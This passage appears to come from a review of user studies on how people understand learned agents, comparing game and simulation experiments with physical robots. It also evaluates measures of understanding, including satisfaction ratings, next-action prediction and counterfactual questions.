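Sheidlower and colleagues set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and asked 14 people to watch it, to see whether its physical presence changed what people wanted to know. The arm repeatedly tried to put cans of soup on a shelf. It had learned the task through Diffusion Policy, a form of imitation learning, and usually succeeded, but it sometimes missed the can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it.

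Most people again rated all four kinds of information useful. Unlike in the online study, no kind was rated significantly more useful than another, though 14 people are too few to show that they were equal. The comments were more practical. Several people asked how much space the robot needed, which nobody had raised online. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone". The visit took five to ten minutes, and nobody had to predict what the arm would do.

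*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gave people a larger role. Its robot learns a reward from demonstrations and has to work out which parts of the task its teacher neglected. A person showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop was unimportant to the teacher or just hard to keep in mind.

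The robot's model of its teacher is a version of inverse planning with the roles reversed:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Each φᵢ measures one feature of the whole movement, such as its distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about that feature. Every feature has its own βᵢ instead of sharing a single β, and βᵢ describes how consistently the teacher attended to that feature. If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ.

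The program looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies. If the mug never tilts by more than two degrees, but passes the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres, the teacher was probably attending to the tilt and not the laptop. The robot then says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. The researchers told them that the arm should keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement that was best according to its current reward, so that people could see what it was getting wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

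The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available movements. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its movement. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.001), though small on this scale.

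The explanation helped largely by changing how the program interpreted people's next demonstrations, not only by improving them. After naming a feature, the program gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this weighting, the learned reward got worse even in the explanation condition. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

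The experiment still provides some of the most direct evidence of what people learn from watching a real robot. After seeing the arm move, participants often reported concentrating on the wrong feature in their teaching, although they knew all four aims and were standing beside the arm. After hearing which feature was missing, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on that one. Because these reports describe what people emphasised in teaching, some participants may have noticed the real problem but chosen to demonstrate something else. The experiment also ensured that the explanation was always correct, which would not be the case in normal use.

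People's ratings of workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the movement and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to correct.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot showed people two possible movements and asked which was better. The 12 participants saw these movements in simulation, because a real arm could not safely carry out all of them. A safety filter would have limited the robot to acceptable behaviour, but a program that never learns what people reject may rate bad movements too highly.

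People answered ten questions about each of two neglected features. Naming the feature first significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001). It also reduced people's workload, made the questions easier to answer and raised their ratings of how well they understood the questions' purpose. These ratings do not show whether people knew what the robot had learned. As in the first study, the method processes answers differently after an explanation, so the improvement may not come only from better answers.

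Telling people which feature to focus on also had a drawback. In tests with simulated people, when the original demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers were all about the named feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One human participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature.

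### Opponents at the table

People who play sport against a robot can test their ideas about it, as players of Go and Overcooked can. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that played 29 matches against people it had not faced before and won 13. It beat every beginner, won 55 per cent of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced.

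The robot learned its basic skills by maximising a reward in simulation. The researchers used an evolutionary method, which tries many small random changes to a policy and moves it towards those that score better. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms had produced jerkier movements. To keep the simulation realistic, they started each simulated shot from a ball recorded in real play. They then let the robot play against people, added the new balls to the recordings and trained it again.

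The robot learned to play each shot of a rally as a separate task. During training, each attempt began when the opponent hit the ball and ended when the robot returned or missed it, and the main reward was for getting the ball back on the table, not for winning the point. It had 17 skills trained this way, some with extra rewards for hitting hard or aiming at a target. A second program, partly learned and partly designed by hand, chose a skill for each ball. An opponent who assumed the robot was building towards a winning shot would have overestimated how far ahead it had learned to plan.

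The strongest players noticed that the robot handled underspin badly, and its record shows that it did return fewer balls as the underspin increased. This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, because the players made a specific claim that the researchers could check. It is weaker evidence than the amateur's victories over superhuman Go programs, because the strongest players could have beaten the robot without knowing about this weakness.

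The robot also updated its estimate of how well each skill worked against the current opponent after every shot, so its behaviour could change during a match. An opponent who noticed that it usually returned a certain serve with its forehand might later find that it no longer did.

Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that twelve teams entered the first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, where legged robots had to choose their own shots. Teams often trained their robots with both rewards and human examples. Tsinghua University's team rewarded its robot for returning the ball, penalised it for missing and used recordings of human movement to make its style more like a person's, according to *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报.

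At the opening ceremony, the Olympic champion Ding Ning played a 20-shot rally with a humanoid robot. Luo Ping, who leads the University of Hong Kong's team, told 新京报, in *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), that Ding was playing gently to keep the rally going. Even so, her shots went much further to each side than those in the training, and Luo was surprised when the robot took large steps to reach them. His expertise in building such robots was evidently not enough for him to predict what this one would do outside its usual range.

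The former tennis champion Zheng Jie tested another humanoid harder on the same day. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes how Zheng hit a high, looping ball, and the robot, forced to move from side to side, lost its balance and fell on its back. It got up within seconds. Zheng's shots beat the robot in that rally, but one fall can't show whether they would work again.

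Opponents may also misjudge what a humanoid can see. The table tennis robots at the Games had no cameras of their own, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). They followed the ball through ten cameras, eight overhead and two near the net. A player who expected the robot to lose sight of the ball when its head turned away would be wrong, because the head played no part in tracking the ball.

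## Which findings carry over from games to physical robots

Most of the controlled experiments on explaining learned agents used games or simulations. Whether their results apply to physical robots depends on what has to carry over. That could be a *finding about people*, such as their readiness to see a purpose in behaviour; an *explanation method*, such as reward bars; a *measure*, such as next-action prediction; or one person's *mental model*, formed by watching a simulation and then applied to the real robot.

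The most direct evidence on what carries over concerns findings about people, because researchers have often compared people's responses to the same robot in the room and on a screen. Most of these comparisons cover how people feel about a robot, not whether they can predict what it will do. *Can you see how I learn?* studied people's ideas about how robots learn and found that the same four themes fitted a cleaning robot on a grid and a robot arm, but both robots were simulated.

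There is less evidence that findings about explanation methods and measures carry over to physical robots. Cruz and colleagues tested the same kinds of answer with simulated robots and with a real Nao robot on video, but measured only how useful people found the answers. Sheidlower and colleagues collected ratings both online and beside a real robot arm, but asked for predictions only online.

Direct evidence is scarcest for mental models. In a proper test, people would study a simulated robot and then predict what the physical one will do. The closest evidence so far is an anecdote about Luo Ping, whose own table tennis robot surprised him when a champion hit the ball wider than in training. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) offers a design that researchers could adapt. People did the same assembly task with a robot in a laboratory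 and in a simulation. Both versions used identical pictures of the task and a "traffic light" to regulate how fast people worked, so that the researchers could compare their strategies.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments with robots and virtual characters. Robots were more persuasive, made a better impression, and led people to perform better when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. People responded no differently to a robot on a screen than to a virtual character on a screen, so Li concluded that physical presence matters more than having a physical body. The survey relied on the direction of each effect, so it can't show how large the benefit is.

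Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015) measured one such effect in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* Thirty-nine people played sudoku with either a real Nao robot, an animated copy on a screen, or the copy added to a live picture of the table. The robot gradually began to malfunction, admitted it had a computer virus, and said it was afraid of losing its memory. A researcher then came in and reset it. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so no learned policy was involved.

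Participants then rated their feelings on a scale from 24 to 120. Empathy averaged 66 for the real robot, 55 for the one on the screen and 56 for the one in the live picture. The difference between the real robot and the one on the screen is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. But those two groups had only 26 people in total, and the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.7. The animated robots also looked smaller and made no motor noise.

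Ten years later, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that each compared the same type of robot in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. It covers responses related to those in the empathy experiment but does not repeat that experiment.

| Response | Studies | People | Average correlation with how the robot appeared | 95 per cent interval |
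|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the robot as human-like | 11 | 642 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Feeling that it is a real social partner | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero, but the intervals include sizeable effects. A correlation of 0.41 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, as large as the one Seo and colleagues found for empathy. The results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. Presence may therefore matter only in some situations, which would fit both the averages and the individual studies that found a clear effect.

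The same team has since argued for finding out which situations those are. They suggest that a virtual robot may be enough for studying how people respond to speech or persuasion, while a physical one may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a shared space or physical risk (reported in Hindi, 2026, *Do robots need bodies?*). Experiments on gaze are consistent with the first suggestion. *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Friebe et al., 2023) tested how strongly a robot's gaze directs people's attention, using a task that involved no touching and little use of space, and found no significant difference between a robot in the room and one on a video link.

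A robot's presence can also affect ratings of understanding and trust differently. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), people followed spoken instructions for a repair that involved moving wires and checking a lamp. They rated their own understanding almost the same as people did in an earlier online version (4.25 and 4.21), but their ratings of trust and competence were lower, at 4.87 compared with 5.74 (p = 0.037). The physical version was also more demanding because people had to handle real wires, so the robot's presence may not explain the drop. The result is still a reason not to use trust ratings from a screen to estimate trust in a real machine.

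### From four moves to continuous motion

In Frozen Lake, the agent chooses one of four separate moves at each step, so someone guessing the next move at random has a one in four chance of being right. A robot arm has no comparable "next action". If an arm has seven joints and its policy sends each of them a new command 20 times a second, a three-second reach for a cup takes 420 commands. Even if each joint could only move forward, move back or stay still, there would be 2,187 combinations at each instant, and real commands can take any value within a range.

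People can't predict those commands and don't need to. A person beside the arm wants to know whether it will succeed, which object it is reaching for or what step comes next. Researchers already divide tasks into steps to score robots. For example, *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) splits putting a mug on a plate into reaching for the mug, lifting it and placing it. A test could ask observers how many of these steps the robot will complete.

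Asking people what a robot will do next measures something different from asking them to predict an agent's next action in a game. Almost any robot that has lifted a mug will try to put it somewhere, so an observer can predict the next step just by knowing what mugs are for. To show that they know the robot's policy, the observer would have to predict where this particular robot tends to fail, or which of two sensible routes it will take.

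Another option is to score the whole movement. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a robot's predictability as:

predictability = (1/N) × log P(movement | goal, situation)

Here N is the number of short steps in the movement, and P is the probability that an observer who knows the goal would give to the movement. If the probability of a movement is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the score is the average of their logarithms. For example, if an observer gives each of four steps a 40 per cent chance, the score is −0.92. If another robot takes three steps that the observer gave an 80 per cent chance each, then makes a lunge that the observer gave 1 per cent, its score is −1.32. The second robot counts as less predictable, although most of its steps were more expected. For continuous motion, probability densities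 replace the percentages.

To use the formula, researchers need a model of what people expect. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest fitting this model to movements people demonstrate and to the moments when people intervene or correct the robot. They present this as a direction for research and recommend checking the model against how well people anticipate the robot.

Several explanation methods, including HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars and the counterfactual pictures in *GANterfactual-RL*, depend on a short list of actions. To use them on a robot arm, developers would have to reduce its movements to a few options or compare whole movements. The resulting explanations would differ from those tested in games, so researchers would need to test their benefits again.

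### Sensing errors, risk and appearance

In a simple game, people see the agent's choices directly, but a robot's movements are the combined result of its sensors, policy and body. An agent in the Frozen Lake game always knows which square it is on, whereas a robot has to estimate where things are. If its gripper closes beside a can, the policy may have chosen the wrong action, or the estimate of the can's position from the camera may have been wrong. An observer who assumes that the robot sees what people see will blame the policy in both cases. Pagliarani and colleagues give a similar example: a robot that hesitates may be acting cautiously, giving way, replanning or failing. In soft robots, the body can also stretch and recoil, so the part that touches a person may not move as commanded.

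Failure also has different consequences in games and with physical robots. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a single unexplained lunge by a robot may matter more than many normal trials. Game experiments usually score people by the share of questions they answer correctly, so someone who predicted every ordinary movement and missed only the dangerous one could still score well.

People also react to a robot's appearance and manner, which may have nothing to do with its policy. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, asked 50 people to talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, but at other times it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions.

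These mistakes reduced trust and made people less likely to take the robot's advice, whether it moved or not. When the robot was expressive, mistakes also raised people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and higher levels went with lower trust in the robot. Its gestures changed how people reacted to a mistake, even though they gave no information about the quality of its advice. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* notes that all the participants were young men and that researchers controlled the robot. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to mistakes by a learned policy, but it shows a reaction that a dot moving through a maze is unlikely to provoke.

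### When a policy behaves differently on the robot

Someone who understands a simulated agent perfectly could still be wrong about the robot it controls. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, trained agents for a version of air hockey in which a paddle has to hit a falling puck into a small target. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a chosen goal, rather than maximising a reward designed for the task. Their new version gives more weight in training to the moments around contact with the puck.

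All training took place in simulation, with added noise to imitate real sensors. The policies then controlled a real robot arm without further training.

| Training method | Success rate in simulation | Targets hit by the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| New contrastive method | 50.0% | 12 of 20 |
| Standard contrastive method | 47.7% | 5 of 20 |
| Older contrastive method with repeated sampling | 46.5% | 2 of 20 |
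| Best of four methods using a reward for success | 21.5% | 0 of 20 |

In simulation, the new method's success rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than the standard method's, a relative difference of about 5 per cent. On the real table, it hit 12 targets in 20 attempts, 2.4 times as many as the standard method's 5. The sample is small, and this difference falls just short of significance in Fisher's exact test (p = 0.054). A third method, which had also been close to the new one in simulation, hit only 2 targets, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.002).

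Shen and colleagues believe that how a policy makes contact with the puck matters more on a real table than in simulation. The new policy struck the puck more consistently and with more upward force. The other contrastive policies touched it only once and could not recover if that touch went wrong. The same trained networks behaved differently on the real table because the sensor readings and physics were different.

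The researchers did not ask anyone to predict how the robot would play. But we can reasonably infer that a person who had watched only the simulation would have wrongly expected the three contrastive policies to do about equally well on the table. That person might also have expected the weaker policies to keep striking the puck after a poor first touch.

In other cases, simulations predict a robot's success well. Xiao and colleagues compared four methods that learn from both videos of people and demonstrations on a robot. Across four tasks, success rates in simulation and on a real arm had a correlation of 0.89. This helps developers choose between methods, but the study had no observers, so it doesn't show that people understand the robots. It also doesn't show that a robot moves the same way in both settings. Xiao and colleagues trained separate policies for the simulation and the real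 arm, and two policies can succeed equally often but fail for different reasons.

Even when a simulation ranks methods correctly, it may not show how much they will differ on a physical robot. The air hockey simulation put the three contrastive methods in the right order but poorly predicted the size of the differences between them on the physical table.

### Trust carried from one task to another

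The owner of a household robot will see it do only some of its tasks before deciding what else to allow. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how people make that decision. In a laboratory fitted out as a small flat, 32 people watched a physical Fetch robot pick up objects or move around the room. In a separate experiment, people sat in a simulated car that parked itself or drove through junctions. The researchers had programmed every success and failure in advance.

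Participants rated their trust in a Fetch robot for three tasks, watched it do two others and then rated the three again. Their trust changed most for tasks of the kind they had just watched, and a little for unrelated tasks. After seeing the robot pick something up, for example, they trusted it about equally to pick up something else. On a seven-point scale, ratings for household tasks of the same kind differed from those for the task they had seen by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other kind. The pattern was the same for a virtual car.

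This finding about how people generalise is one of the few supported by experiments with both a live robot and a simulation, although the two experiments used different machines and tasks. It does not show that people are right to generalise this way. The robot arms that Sheidlower and colleagues studied could do well at one task and badly at a similar one, so someone who trusts such a robot equally with both may be wrongly assuming that tasks that seem similar to a person are also similar for the robot's policy.

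Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, separated two beliefs that a single trust rating combines: what a robot can do and what it is trying to do. Online, 400 people worked with a simulated drone that searched for targets, and decided each time whether to let it choose a location or pay points to take control. The drone followed a fixed formula instead of a learned policy:

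U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

U is the value the drone places on an outcome o, and α sets its attitude to risk. The researchers used 0.8 for a cautious drone and −0.2 for a bold one. Suppose o is the number of targets found, and a capable drone can either find two for certain in clear weather or have a 66 per cent chance of finding four in a thunderstorm. The cautious drone values the safe option at 1.00 and the storm at 0.79, while the bold one values them at 2.46 and 4.04. The cautious drone therefore chooses clear weather and the bold one chooses the storm, even though they are equally capable.

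After five rounds of searching, people decided whether to trust the drone with two new tasks. Mapping needed the same skill as searching but raised a different question of priorities, while firefighting needed a new skill but the same attitude to risk. Ratings of the drone's capability and intention both correlated strongly with overall trust. When deciding whether to hand over control, people considered their beliefs about capability and intention as well as their overall trust. The results suggest that people carry each belief over to new tasks separately.

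Half of the participants thought another person was controlling the drone. They reported significantly more trust, but did not always hand over control more often. Participants also never saw how the new tasks turned out, so there was no correct answer to check their carried-over beliefs against.

### Where researchers have tested the main findings

The table groups some of the main findings by where the listed studies tested them. "Games" includes other simulations, and "robots" includes recordings of real robots.

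| Tested in | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Games only | Reward bars help people say which rewards matter to an agent | Septon and colleagues: simulated driving and Ms. Pacman |
| Games only | HIGHLIGHTS clips help people identify the objects that matter to an agent | Huber and colleagues: Ms. Pacman |
| Games only | Counterfactual pictures help people identify a strategy | *GANterfactual-RL*: Ms. Pacman |
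| Games only | People name an agent's reward better from a video than from its next action | Towers and colleagues: Ms. Pacman |
| Games only | Overall trust alone does not determine whether people hand over control | Xie and colleagues: simulated drone |
| Robots only | An accurate success rate helps people predict success | Sheidlower and colleagues: videos of real arms |
| Robots only | Naming a neglected feature improves the reward that a robot learns from its teacher | Merker and colleagues: real arm |
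| Both | Non-experts prefer a probability of success to a Q-value | Cruz and colleagues: simulated robots and a real Nao on video |
| Both | Trust carries over more to similar tasks | Soh and colleagues: virtual car and live robot |
| Both | The explanation that people prefer may not improve their answers | Tambwekar and colleagues: simulated car; Bauer and colleagues: recordings of a robot arm |
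| Both | People can discover an agent's habits by playing with it | Paleja and colleagues: Overcooked; D'Ambrosio and colleagues: table tennis robot |

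## Which measures of understanding are valid

Whether a finding holds for physical robots also depends on what the researchers measured. A measure of understanding is *valid* if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure and predicts how well people do in a real task. A driving theory test, for example, is valid to the extent that people who pass it know the rules of the road and drive more safely than people who fail. A valid test of how well people understand a learned agent would distinguish people who can predict what the agent will do, correct it or rely on it at the right moments from people who only think they can.

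### How often researchers test people

Many researchers never show their explanations to users. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, or 23 per cent, and notes that an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found the same shortage. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) cites an older review in which 17 of 25 such papers had no user testing. For explainable AI as a whole, it reports that 0.7 per cent of papers tested their methods with people. The reviews chose their papers differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but in all of them most papers lack a test with people.

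Researchers use "objective" in two ways, so a paper may report objective results without having any participants. Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do, such as whether they predict an action correctly. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a software benchmark for comparing explanation methods, use the word only for measures that need no human judgement. They class people's success at predicting an agent as subjective, along with satisfaction and trust. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also divide measures into subjective and objective, and say the field lacks standard criteria for evaluation.

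One of the measures in *XRL-Bench* tests an explanation's *fidelity*, or whether it identifies the inputs the agent uses, without involving people. A program replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks as important with neutral values such as zero, then checks how often the agent still chooses the same action. If replacing speed and height changes most of a spacecraft's actions, an explanation that names them has probably identified inputs the agent uses. Fidelity matters because people who learn from an unfaithful explanation learn something false, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can follow the explanation.

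Xiong and colleagues object that relying too much on human judges rewards explanations for being persuasive. This is a good argument against ratings but a weaker one against prediction tests, because a persuasive but false explanation should lead people to wrong predictions.

### Ratings of satisfaction, trust and understanding

Many researchers base their questionnaires on *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), in which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed scales for satisfaction, trust and similar reactions. Hoffman and colleagues checked the *content validity* of their satisfaction questions by having judges assess whether each one belonged on the scale. The usual formula is:

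content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n is the number of judges who call a question essential and N is the total number of judges. If 15 out of 20 call it essential, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio supports calling the result a satisfaction score, but it does not show that satisfied people understand the system.

Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often adopt these scales without a grounding in survey design. People's answers may depend on who they are and how the researchers word each question. Researchers then often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended audience.

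An experiment with deliberately empty explanations shows that satisfaction can be a very misleading measure of understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. One group practised without explanations, another received useful explanations after each answer, and a third received *placebic* ones, which look like explanations but add no information. Everyone then took a test without help.

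People who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who received empty ones (p = 0.0025), yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Compared with no explanations, useful ones led to significantly higher bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not to significantly smaller errors (p = 0.073). The explanations also taught people about pensions rather than a learned agent. Even so, satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of understanding if they are the same for useful and empty explanations.

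Another problem with trust ratings is that higher is not always better. Qian and colleagues, who studied readable copies of game-playing agents, gave participants a "trust calibration task". Participants watched clips of the original agent and its readable copy playing, then rated their trust in each one's decisions from 1 to 5. Such ratings can measure calibration only if they are compared with how often the agent was right. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns that plausible explanations made up after the event may raise trust without reflecting how the agent decides.

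People also overrate their own understanding. Many think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which *AIDE* (2024) describes as overconfidence about understanding complex systems. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues that found a similar illusion among people who saw explanations of an AI's individual decisions, especially non-experts in the subject. Participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of their mental models.

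The timing of a rating therefore affects the result, and researchers who ask only before the test will tend to get higher ratings. Asking both before and after would show how large the illusion is. Taking a test doesn't always remove overconfidence, though, since people in the Ms. Pacman experiment were often confident in their wrong answers during the test.

The best defence of ratings is that some questions are about opinions. A company that wants to know whether people will use a robot has to find out whether they like it. In the Hanabi study, the scores alone would not have shown that people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Ratings can also show how hard people found a task, which their scores may not.

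Gyevnar and Towers accept most of this defence. They recommend asking about confidence and helpfulness alongside behavioural tests, partly because someone with a strong but false belief about an agent may do worse than someone given no explanation. Their argument is therefore about what a rating can prove, and the pension experiment supports them on that point.

### Descriptions and next actions

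Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their behavioural measures with a small game world in which an agent controls a soldier. Villagers farm, skeletons attack, and the soldier's main task is to protect the villagers.

The most open-ended test is to ask people to describe how the agent decides, then give marks for correct ideas. This can uncover beliefs that nobody would have thought to include in a multiple-choice question. But the score also depends on the marking scheme and on how well people write. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, the people who described the agent best did not always predict it best. Having two people mark the answers independently would at least show how much the score depends on the marker.

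In *next-action prediction*, people predict what the agent will do next, such as whether a soldier will move north, south, east or west, or attack. Researchers can easily check these predictions against the agent's policy. Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge two limits. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so knowing the next one may reveal little about its plans. If the agent has many possible actions, or continuous ones, researchers can offer people only a selection to choose from.

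The next action can also be easy to guess. Suppose an agent has four actions and goes north in 70 per cent of the test questions. Someone who always answers "north" will score 70 per cent without looking at the game. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the gain over that baseline, and the gain as a share of the largest one possible:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

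The table compares results for this agent with results for another that uses its four actions equally often.

| | Agent that uses all four actions equally | Agent that goes north 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Score from always giving the commonest answer | 25% | 70% |
| A person's score | 55% | 76% |
| Gain over the baseline | 30 points | 6 points |
| Corrected score | 40% | 20% |

The person who scored 76 per cent shows less understanding than the person who scored 55 per cent, although a researcher who compared both scores with random guessing, at 25 per cent, would conclude the opposite.

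Someone who scores below the baseline may still have learned something about the agent. Suppose the second agent takes each of its other three actions 10 per cent of the time, and a person has noticed these frequencies but not what triggers each action. If they answer "north" 70 per cent of the time and give each other answer 10 per cent of the time, they will be right only 52 per cent of the time on average. They would do better by always answering "north".

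Another solution is to calculate accuracy for each action and average the results. Someone who always answers "north" gets 100 per cent for that action and zero for the other three, which averages 25 per cent. This average gives rare actions as much weight as common ones. It therefore suits a safety test, where the rare action may be the dangerous one, but it is a poor guide to how often the person would be right in ordinary play.

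Neither correction shows whether an explanation helped. To test this, Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another design, in which each person predicts an agent's move first without explanations and then with them, so that differences in ability between people cancel out. But some people may improve just because they have had longer to think, so the design also needs a group that answers twice without an explanation.

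### Goals, subgoals and changed situations

In *goal prediction*, people say what the soldier is trying to achieve overall, such as protecting the villager, killing skeletons or dying quickly. The answer stays the same when the map changes. Researchers know the correct answer because they chose the reward, unless the agent has learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

In a multiple-choice test of understanding, the wrong options matter as much as the right one. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) used a similar test for language models, asking 20 people which of four objectives best described the trend in a set of responses. A language model wrote the three wrong options after seeing the same responses, which should have made them harder to rule out at a glance.

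The researchers then tested the scores against the 25 per cent expected from guessing, using 200 judgements for each of two ways of choosing examples. Since each person made about ten judgements per method, the judgements weren't independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, 200 judgements would contain only as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the score needed to beat chance would rise from about 30 per cent to about 34 per cent. Many experiments with a few questions per person have the same problem.

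*Subgoal prediction* covers the steps in between. The soldier might be crossing the nearest bridge to reach a skeleton that threatens the villager. For long tasks, including those done by robots, subgoals are often the most useful thing to know. But a trained policy seldom comes with a list of them. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to find the true subgoals and suggest that researchers may have to label them by hand. The test then measures whether people agree with the researchers' interpretation of the agent, which could be wrong.

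*Counterfactual questions* ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In the example, moving the villager three squares closer changes what the soldier does. Researchers can check an answer by making the change and running the policy, so they don't have to interpret the agent's behaviour. Finding the smallest change that works is harder and can take a lot of computation.

Each of these tests also limits which explanations researchers can compare. An explanation that names the agent's next action gives away the answer to a question about that action, and a counterfactual explanation often gives away the answer to a counterfactual question. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some situations and testing people on others.

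### Response time and team scores

Response time is easy to record, but a slow answer may come from careful thought or from confusion. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, Towers and colleagues compared response times for right and wrong answers under four kinds of explanation. They found a difference for only one, the description of the agent's next action, where correct answers took longer (p = 0.029). With four comparisons, one such result is weak evidence. People who spent longer overall were somewhat more accurate, but time accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in their scores. Response time is more useful for comparing explanations that lead to equally accurate answers, because the faster one saves effort.

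A team's score matters most to someone who wants a job done, but Gyevnar and Towers note that a team can score well without any explanation. They also suggest counting conflicts, such as partners blocking each other or attempting the same subtask. This is closer to a test of coordination, but researchers have to define a conflict for each task. A low count may also be due to the agent alone, as with collisions in Overcooked.

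### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

A behavioural test can still measure the wrong behaviour. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two tasks that used the same simulated AI. The AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level, and the researchers scripted it to be right 75 per cent of the time.

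In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. Each person received two types of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
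| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction test did not show that one explanation would help people more than the other. But when people made decisions, explanations that showed similar plates helped them catch significantly more of the AI's mistakes than ingredient lists did (p = 0.01). The ratings were misleading. People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more with similar plates, while people who made decisions trusted it more with ingredient lists, even though the lists left them more likely to accept bad advice.

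Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and accept the AI's recommendation. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they compared only two explanations, for one kind of decision, and the AI was not a learned agent. The study shows that a prediction score can fail to predict how well people make decisions, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

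Whether prediction is a good test of understanding also depends on what the person needs to do. Predicting a robot's behaviour is part of the task for an engineer looking for faults before the robot goes on sale, but it is only a substitute for the task of deciding whether to follow a robot's advice. Gyevnar and Towers allow for this by separating measures for finding faults from measures for teamwork, but they are not cautious enough about next-action prediction when the aim is to support decisions.

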